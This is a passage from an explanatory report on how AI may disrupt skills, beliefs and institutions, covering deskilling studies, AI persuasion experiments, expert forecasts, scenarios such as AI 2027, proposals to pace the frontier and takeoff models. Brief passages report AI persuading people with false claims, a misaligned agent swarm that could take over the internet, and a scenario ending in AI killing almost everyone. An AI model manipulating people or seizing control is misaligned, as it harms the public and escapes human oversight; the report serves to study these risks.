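Florida's rule works only if lawyers can still check a citation themselves, and curl's maintainers can judge AI-written reports only because they know the code. If people lose these skills as they use AI, each new model could leave them less able to cope with the next. Researchers can test part of this by having people work with AI and then without it.

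### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help, and the model could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

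The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone.

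Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
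| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. But people can evidently still learn while using AI, and the design of the software matters too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built AI tutor gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used an ordinary assistant, although the margin of error was wide (0.10 to 1.05).

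Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. The gap also reflects a failure to learn something new, rather than the loss of an existing skill. If it recurred with every new library, then after ten libraries a programmer would be behind on all ten, but no further behind on each. The harm would compound only if a poor grasp of one library made the next harder to learn. That is plausible for general ideas like running tasks in parallel, but Shen and Tamkin did not test it.

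GPT-4o could only chat in this experiment. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because users don't have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

### Doctors before and after AI

Experienced workers have more skill to lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was installed.

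In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The article appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Its title refers to a "risk" of deskilling, and the evidence supports little more than that. The clinics carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more tired, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few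 months earlier. In trials, such AI usually raises detection, so either something else lowered it that winter or the doctors had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of whether any loss of skill lasts. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

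A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real loss, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. But a loss as large as the Polish one would fall outside the Norwegian margins of error for both groups, if the two measures are comparable. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Those doctors may have been relying on it out of habit, and the habit may fade once the AI is gone.

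Other evidence also weighs against lasting damage. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI later did better work, but they studied only six doctors.

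Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study followed doctors through a second, better AI tool. If each new tool cut doctors' unaided detection rate by 21%, as in Poland, the rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, then 17.7%, then 13.9%. If the Norwegian pattern is right, the rate would return to about 28% each time doctors stopped using a tool, and the losses would not accumulate. However, clinics are unlikely to stop using the tools, so even a reversible loss could last as long as the tools are in use.

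### Dependence on a tool and loss of ability

A person can depend on AI without having lost any ability. Suppose an editor scores 60 alone and 80 with AI. If she scores 60 again when the AI is unavailable, she depends on it for the extra 20 points, but her own ability hasn't declined. If she scores 50, she has lost some ability. A trainee who would have reached 60 by practising might also score only 50 because AI did the work she would have practised on, but she never had the ability that the editor lost.

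Most of the experimental evidence on writing and analysis shows dependence on AI. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails, performance reviews and social media posts, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not without it, and compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Neither finding means that people became worse at the work than they were before using AI.

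Surveys suggest a wider effect on reasoning. One by Gerlich found that frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking. But people who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more, so the survey can't show which came first.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they less often break a large problem into parts or step through code line by line to find a fault. They also learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially, but are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. Some of the old habits may no longer be needed, just as most programmers today manage without being able to write machine code. But breaking a problem into parts is useful in any kind of engineering, so losing that habit could do harm well beyond software.

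In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 73.7% of the developers surveyed named over-dependence on AI as a problem and 64.2% named declining skills. Yet 19 of the 20 people interviewed for the same study said they made sure they understood unfamiliar work before handing it to AI. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or people may see dependence more easily in their colleagues than in themselves.

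Most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI. Some had set their own rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, though they still asked about business rules and overall design. A senior developer who answers fewer basic questions has more time for other work, but may be slower to notice that a junior is struggling.

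AI also helps people do things they could not do before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on such work. Choudhuri asked what AI had made possible, which was bound to bring out gains, and didn't test what the developers could do alone. Someone who built a first mobile app with AI may therefore have learned a new skill or come to depend on AI.

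Chatbots also seem to be changing how people talk. Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in recorded academic talks used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI helped write. The change in vocabulary is harmless, but it shows that habits can spread unintentionally from AI to people.

### Persuasion and how long it lasts

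If AI can change how people talk, it may also change what they believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the three studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

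AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. Professional canvassers managed about 7. In a further study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

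The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

When the researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the effect of AI on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

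Whether repeated conversations add up depends on how the effect fades, which one follow-up isn't enough to establish. If it fades at a constant rate, half of it disappears every 3.6 months. With a similar conversation once a year, opinion would peak at 14.3 points above its starting level, compared with 12.9 after the first conversation, so very little would accumulate. But most of the effect may fade within weeks and leave 1.9 points permanently, in which case ten yearly conversations would produce a lasting shift of 19 points.

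The effects of frequent conversations could accumulate in either case. At the constant rate, one conversation a month would shift views by 74 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts in the middle of a 100-point scale. People must therefore become harder to persuade eventually, and conversations with different AI models may also push them in opposite directions. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing repeated conversations directly. Even a second follow-up after another ten months would help, because at the constant rate only about 0.3 points would remain by then.

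### Why people may not notice gradual change

People can resist a change in their skills or beliefs only if they notice it, and the way they learn about a trend affects how large it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), some participants saw a warming town's winter temperatures, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each year. The two trends were equally strong, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own summary. Yet those who saw the lake data thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that its temperature had changed more. Further experiments suggested that a run of yes-or-no results creates an illusion of a sudden change, while people attribute the fluctuations in a temperature graph to ordinary variation.

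News stories about AI often report yes-or-no results, such as whether a model has passed an exam. Suppose a model's score on a law exam rises by two points a month, from 50% to 74% in a year, and the pass mark is 70%. A graph of the scores would show steady progress, but a list of pass-or-fail results would show ten failures and then a pass every month. Someone who saw only the list might think that AI had suddenly learned law and then stopped improving.

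*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) used Twitter posts to study how quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal. It found that people judge what is normal by roughly the past two to eight years of weather. Once unusual temperatures had lasted that long, people remarked on them less. They had stopped noticing the change but had not adapted to it, since the language of their posts showed that extreme heat and cold still made them just as unhappy.

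People can miss a very large total change if their idea of "normal" keeps shifting. If conditions change by one unit a year and people compare each year with the average of the previous five, they notice a gap of three units, whether the change has been going on for ten years or fifty. If the change speeds up to two units a year, the gap doubles to six. People might therefore notice AI accelerating but overlook how much a steady advance had already changed.

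Both studies concern climate, and neither tested beliefs about AI. According to Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, Moore and colleagues did not show any effect on beliefs about climate change either. Changes in AI may also be easier to notice than changes in the weather, because new models have names and launch dates. Some people do notice how AI affects them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users correctly reported learning less than the other group. Researchers could adapt the lake experiment by showing one group an AI model's monthly scores and another only whether it passed or failed.

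### Public opinion since 2021

Repeated surveys can show whether opinion about AI changes suddenly or gradually. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

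Concern rose by 14 points in eight months and then hardly moved for nearly two years, while companies kept releasing more capable models. This pattern looks more like a single shock to opinion than a response to each new model. The jump has no single obvious cause, because those eight months included the rapid spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from well-known researchers that AI might cause human extinction.

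A stable percentage doesn't mean people have adjusted. Some may have become used to AI while others grew more worried. A person who feared cheating in schools in 2023 may have feared for her job by 2025 and given the same answer both times. These figures also predate the breach of Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. To measure the effect of such an incident, pollsters would need to ask the same question shortly before it, shortly after it and a year later.

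### Tracking people for years

Pollsters can repeat a question for decades, but most experiments on AI end within hours or months. By the time researchers publish an experiment, companies have usually replaced the model it tested. Shen and Tamkin tested GPT-4o, which was more than a year and a half old when their paper appeared. If a new generation arrived every six months, a three-year experiment would span six of them, and its results would combine their effects. Researchers could separate these effects by giving each upgrade to a random half of hospitals or firms and keeping the others on the older version for a while.

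Finding people who don't use AI is also becoming difficult. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. These participants were paid and had an incentive to finish quickly, as employees do. If most of a comparison group secretly uses AI, even a large effect will look small.

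Slow losses are hard to detect. The Polish study had a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. A skill that declined by two points a year would need more than two years to fall by that much, and detecting a two-point fall within one year would take about five times as many examinations.

An experiment on individuals also leaves everything around them unchanged. A programmer who learns little about the Python library Trio can ask a colleague who knows it well. If every programmer of her generation learned the same way, and firms hired fewer beginners, there might be no such colleague in fifteen years.

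## Expert forecasts and written scenarios

Experiments can't show how today's programmers would fare in an economy full of AI systems that nobody has built yet, so people have to rely on forecasts. Most forecasts of self-improving AI concern what the systems will be able to do, and far fewer concern the effects on jobs, schools or governments. A small survey in 2025 showed that people who agree about the capabilities can disagree enormously about the social effects.

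### A threefold acceleration

For this survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

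METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have increased a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

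METR also asked the experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI already did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so most of their disagreement about acceleration disappeared.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the effects on society. METR asked both groups about four extreme events, using measures such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which left them far apart. For instance, if both had tripled their estimates, 18% would have become 54%, but 0.5% would have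 become only 1.5%.

The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided about AGI and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes.

Questions like these can detect only sudden shocks. If world energy use rose by 15% a year, it would double in five years but never within a single year, and a decade of gradual job losses might not be detected either. The groups were also so small that one person changing their answer could move a median, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey is better evidence of where people disagree than of how likely these events are.

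### Slow adjustment and dates for AGI

AI researchers often worry that society will adjust too slowly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 interviews, researchers raised what Field and colleagues call adaptation lag, the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it while laws and institutions fall behind.

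In interviews, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they had seen sceptical arguments proved wrong in their own work. Sceptics answered that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. The interviews don't show who is right, and the sample may be unrepresentative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

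Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher count for internal use, 17 of 25. Secrecy would mean larger jumps between the models customers see. If a company used three generations of models internally and released only the fourth, its customers would get four generations of progress at once.

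The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median probability of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100. To count as AGI, AI has to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%.

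According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in the panel's early surveys expected major effects on society by 2040, though they disagreed widely about the speed. Many therefore seem to expect great disruption well before AGI, which is closer to a cumulative process than to a single shock when AGI arrives.

The institute had to revise its report on one early question after a reader noticed that it had wrongly presented panelists' answers as probabilities. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description of AI progress. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid progress while giving it no chance.

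### The warning from 22 researchers

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a warning about automated AI research. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models, because companies can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel.

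Dong's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the paper's main calculation. If AI fully automates AI research, and additional research effort keeps producing as much progress as it has in the past, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself, which Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures leave in doubt.

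The researchers regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists obstacles they acknowledge, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They are also unsure how one would affect society. New technologies might have to wait until companies have built supply chains for them, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

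Chan and colleagues warn that AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks and large-scale labour disruption could arrive much faster than society can adapt. The five-week figure describes only the speed of AI research, so it doesn't measure how far society would fall behind. They recommend emergency plans, which suit a single shock, and lasting measures such as a speed limit on capability growth, which would also help with cumulative disruption. The signatories' prominence is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but their agreement is weaker evidence than 22 independent forecasts would be, because researchers who disagreed would not have signed.

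### Three scenarios

Other writers describe how the transition might unfold. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows an invented company, OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

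In this scenario, the public learns about new systems months late, and then the systems come too quickly for anyone to adjust between them. The disruption starts out cumulative but ends as something close to a single shock. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI, but a small group holds most of the power.

Even if software improved this fast, factories, armies and governments probably could not change as quickly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors point to the Second World War, when American car makers switched to building tanks and bombers within a few years. This shows that industry can change much faster than it usually does, but the government was paying for that change and the public mostly supported it. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding a few years later than the original scenario did.

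In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to adjust as AI spreads. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so its effects could still be very large. Laboratories may invent methods quickly, but firms have to redesign their work to use them, and hospitals need evidence that they are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the main economic effects to take decades. Each profession would face many changes, but mostly at a pace it could absorb.

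The comparison with electricity fails if AI can do the redesigning itself, or take over existing jobs that need no redesign. People have also taken up chatbots unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users overstates adoption. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their reply was a good one for chatbots, but it is weaker for agents that can work for hours without a person.

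In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with the *AI 2027* team for the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement about AI's effects on society is therefore about whether strong AGI will arrive this decade.

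OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to progress quickly but people to experience the change as gradual. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that the takeoff has started and describes AI's current contribution to AI research as a "larval" form of self-improvement. He argues that exponential growth always looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, and he expects people to get used to each advance and soon demand the next. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

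If AI capability doubles every year, rules written two years ago apply to systems four times as capable as those they were written for, whether the year is 2026 or 2036. But self-improvement may shorten the doubling time. If it falls to six months, the same two-year delay makes the systems 16 times as capable.

The study of Twitter posts about the weather and the argument about gradual disempowerment also suggest that a change can feel gentle and still be harmful. Altman himself now wants a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his response to Amodei's proposal in September 2026: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

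### Why a vivid scenario is not a probability

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

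The specific months, quantities and characters in *AI 2027* make it easy to imagine and very unlikely to come true exactly. Its authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AGI, though most of them thought a later date more likely than not. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, can reasonably set a story in 2027 while believing there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

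A missed date is weak evidence against the pattern of disruption a scenario describes. If AI research accelerated in 2031 and overwhelmed governments within months, *AI 2027* would have the dates wrong but could still be right about how AI disrupts society.

The three scenarios can overlap, so dividing 100% probability among them would also be a mistake. AI research could accelerate as in *AI 2027* while hospitals adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and many people might find the whole process as gradual as Altman does. Or all three could be wrong, for instance if progress stopped.

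### Track records

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. On the measures they could quantify, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027.

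Progress since then may have been faster. METR estimates that capability at Anthropic has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is above the scenario's 50% speed-up for early 2026, though the two figures measure different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, and the events of 2025 are little evidence for or against the scenario's most dramatic claims, which concern what superhuman AI would do to society.

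In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. The experts could still be overestimating AI's effects on society.

Amodei forecasts AI's capabilities separately from their effects. In January 2026 he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, but thought it would take up to five years to displace half of entry-level knowledge workers because AI takes time to spread. Fortune (2026) observes that he has been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less reliable about their effects.

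Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people predicted AI progress in 2025. About half the questions concerned benchmarks, and the rest covered real-world effects such as cyberattacks and companies' revenue. People who expected AGI soon were about as accurate as people who expected it much later. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence for anyone's forecast for the next ten, just as exponential and faster-than-exponential curves are hard to tell apart at first.

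Nobody can check the accuracy of the long-range forecasts yet. Around 2000, the AI researchers Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast was 2050.

### Buying an extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is the breach of Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

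Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He considers today's models much more informative. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used that time for alignment. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how to use AI.

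A slowdown long enough for alignment research may be too short for society to adapt. If new disruption stopped completely for two years, an institution with an absorption time of 36 months would absorb 37% of its remaining strain, and one with an absorption time of ten years would absorb only 13%. A software firm with an absorption time of two months would absorb almost all of its strain. A year or two would therefore be enough only for institutions that absorb half of a disruption in well under a year. The real benefit would also be smaller, because Amodei wants to slow progress, not stop it.

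In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the difference in speed between AI and political institutions by comparing the institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would limit the speed of self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Such a law would give society more time between models without delaying the first one, because the company could still sell that model during the wait.

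Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very uncertain distributions.

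Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risks very small would take "many years of slowdown", probably under an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerously capable AI is six generations away, in which case the six waits would total only 12 weeks.

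Even the longer delay would give society little relief. In five months, an institution with an absorption time of 36 months could absorb only about 9% of the strain it already carried.

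## What a quantitative forecast has to include

Lifland's estimate of the delay came from a simulation of AI research. How much strain society could absorb in the extra months was calculated separately, using an invented absorption time. A forecast of disruption has to include both AI research and society's ability to absorb strain in one model, so that changes in society can also affect AI research. Three well-known simulations cover much of the AI research but little of how society absorbs strain.

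### Simulations of AI progress

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = software quality × hardware operations per dollar × dollars spent

so the growth rates of the three factors add up. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. In a rough calculation, human investment alone raises effective compute about threefold a year, which closes that gap in eight years. In the full model, AI also takes over part of the research and makes the economy grow faster. The median time across many simulations was then 2.9 years, with a tenth of them below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

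This model represents society mainly as a source of money. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spend much more. A task counts as automatable if firms could profitably rearrange their work around AI within a year, whether or not any firm does so. The model leaves out the lag between developing AI and deploying it, so the 2.9 years refer to what AI could do, and people might lose their jobs much later.

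Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating his model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy more fully. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. For example, if automation began at 10³² operations and finished at 10³⁶, AI could do half of the tasks at 10³⁴.

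The tasks in GATE are complements, meaning that more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Output therefore depends on what happens to displaced workers, but GATE allows only two extremes, in which they either all move at once to tasks that AI can't yet do or never work again. Suppose the economy's effective labour is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, and AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantity. Effective labour then quadruples if the displaced workers move to the other half, but only doubles if they stop working.

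An imaginary planner makes every decision in GATE, aiming to maximise the consumption of an average household. Displaced workers therefore share fully in the gains even if they never find another job, and the model doesn't calculate wages. It makes rapid change costly only for chips and other capital. It leaves out retraining and job search, so neither takes any time.

The AI Futures Project models AI research in more detail and the economy in less detail. Its first stage extends the trend in METR's time horizon, adjusting for computing power, staff and help from AI, until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself, and in some simulations it becomes superintelligent.

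Much of the third stage depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. If only improvements in research taste count, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. If the first took a year, five doublings would take 7.4 years. If each doubling instead took 30% less time than the last, five would take 2.8 years. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

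The model outputs dates for these milestones. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the fully automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The model represents society only through the assumed growth of staff and computing power. It leaves out automation of the wider economy and converts research skill into general ability very roughly.

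### What these models leave out

A forecast that derives disruption from AI progress first needs a generation time, the interval between one model and the next. GATE adds computing power to its largest training run continuously, instead of training one model after another. This is a reasonable way to track growth over decades, but it removes the intervals in which institutions could recover, so GATE can't show whether strain would fall between releases.

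The forecast also needs a diffusion delay, the time between a model's release and its ordinary use, which may shrink as firms get used to adopting AI. If a model released in 2027 took five years to reach ordinary use, its successor in 2028 took four and the next in 2029 took three, all three would arrive in 2032. Office workers would then experience a single shock from what researchers had seen as three separate steps.

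Averages across the economy can also mislead. GATE ranks tasks only by how hard they are for AI and doesn't separate mental from manual work. If offices and building sites employed the same number of people, and AI could do 80% of the tasks in offices but none of those on building sites, the average of 40% would describe neither. Absorption times also differ, from perhaps two months in a software firm to decades in an occupation that adjusts only as people retire. A forecast that used one average for both would overstate how long the disruption lasts in the software firm and understate it in the occupation.

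Correlation between sectors affects how likely several are to be overloaded at once. Suppose each of ten sectors has a 10% chance of being overloaded in a given year, so that on average one is. If the sectors are independent, the chance that at least five are overloaded in the same year is about one in 600. If they are always overloaded together, it is one in ten. AI probably moves the chance towards one in ten, because many sectors use the same few models and receive upgrades at the same time. A forecast that treated the sectors as independent would greatly underestimate the risk that displaced workers have no other sector to move to.

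A forecast has to include the probability of crossing a threshold, even when the central estimate is below it. If the median strain is 4 units and an institution fails at 5, a third of the simulations may still end in failure, and a forecast that gives only the median would not show this.

A forecast has to include losses that never fade. Suppose a tenth of each disruption is permanent in the repeated-disruption model with yearly releases and an absorption time of 36 months. After 20 releases, the temporary part has levelled off at about 4.3 units, but the permanent part has reached 2.0 and is still rising. A model in which all losses fade would omit the permanent part and overstate how much a pause could repair.

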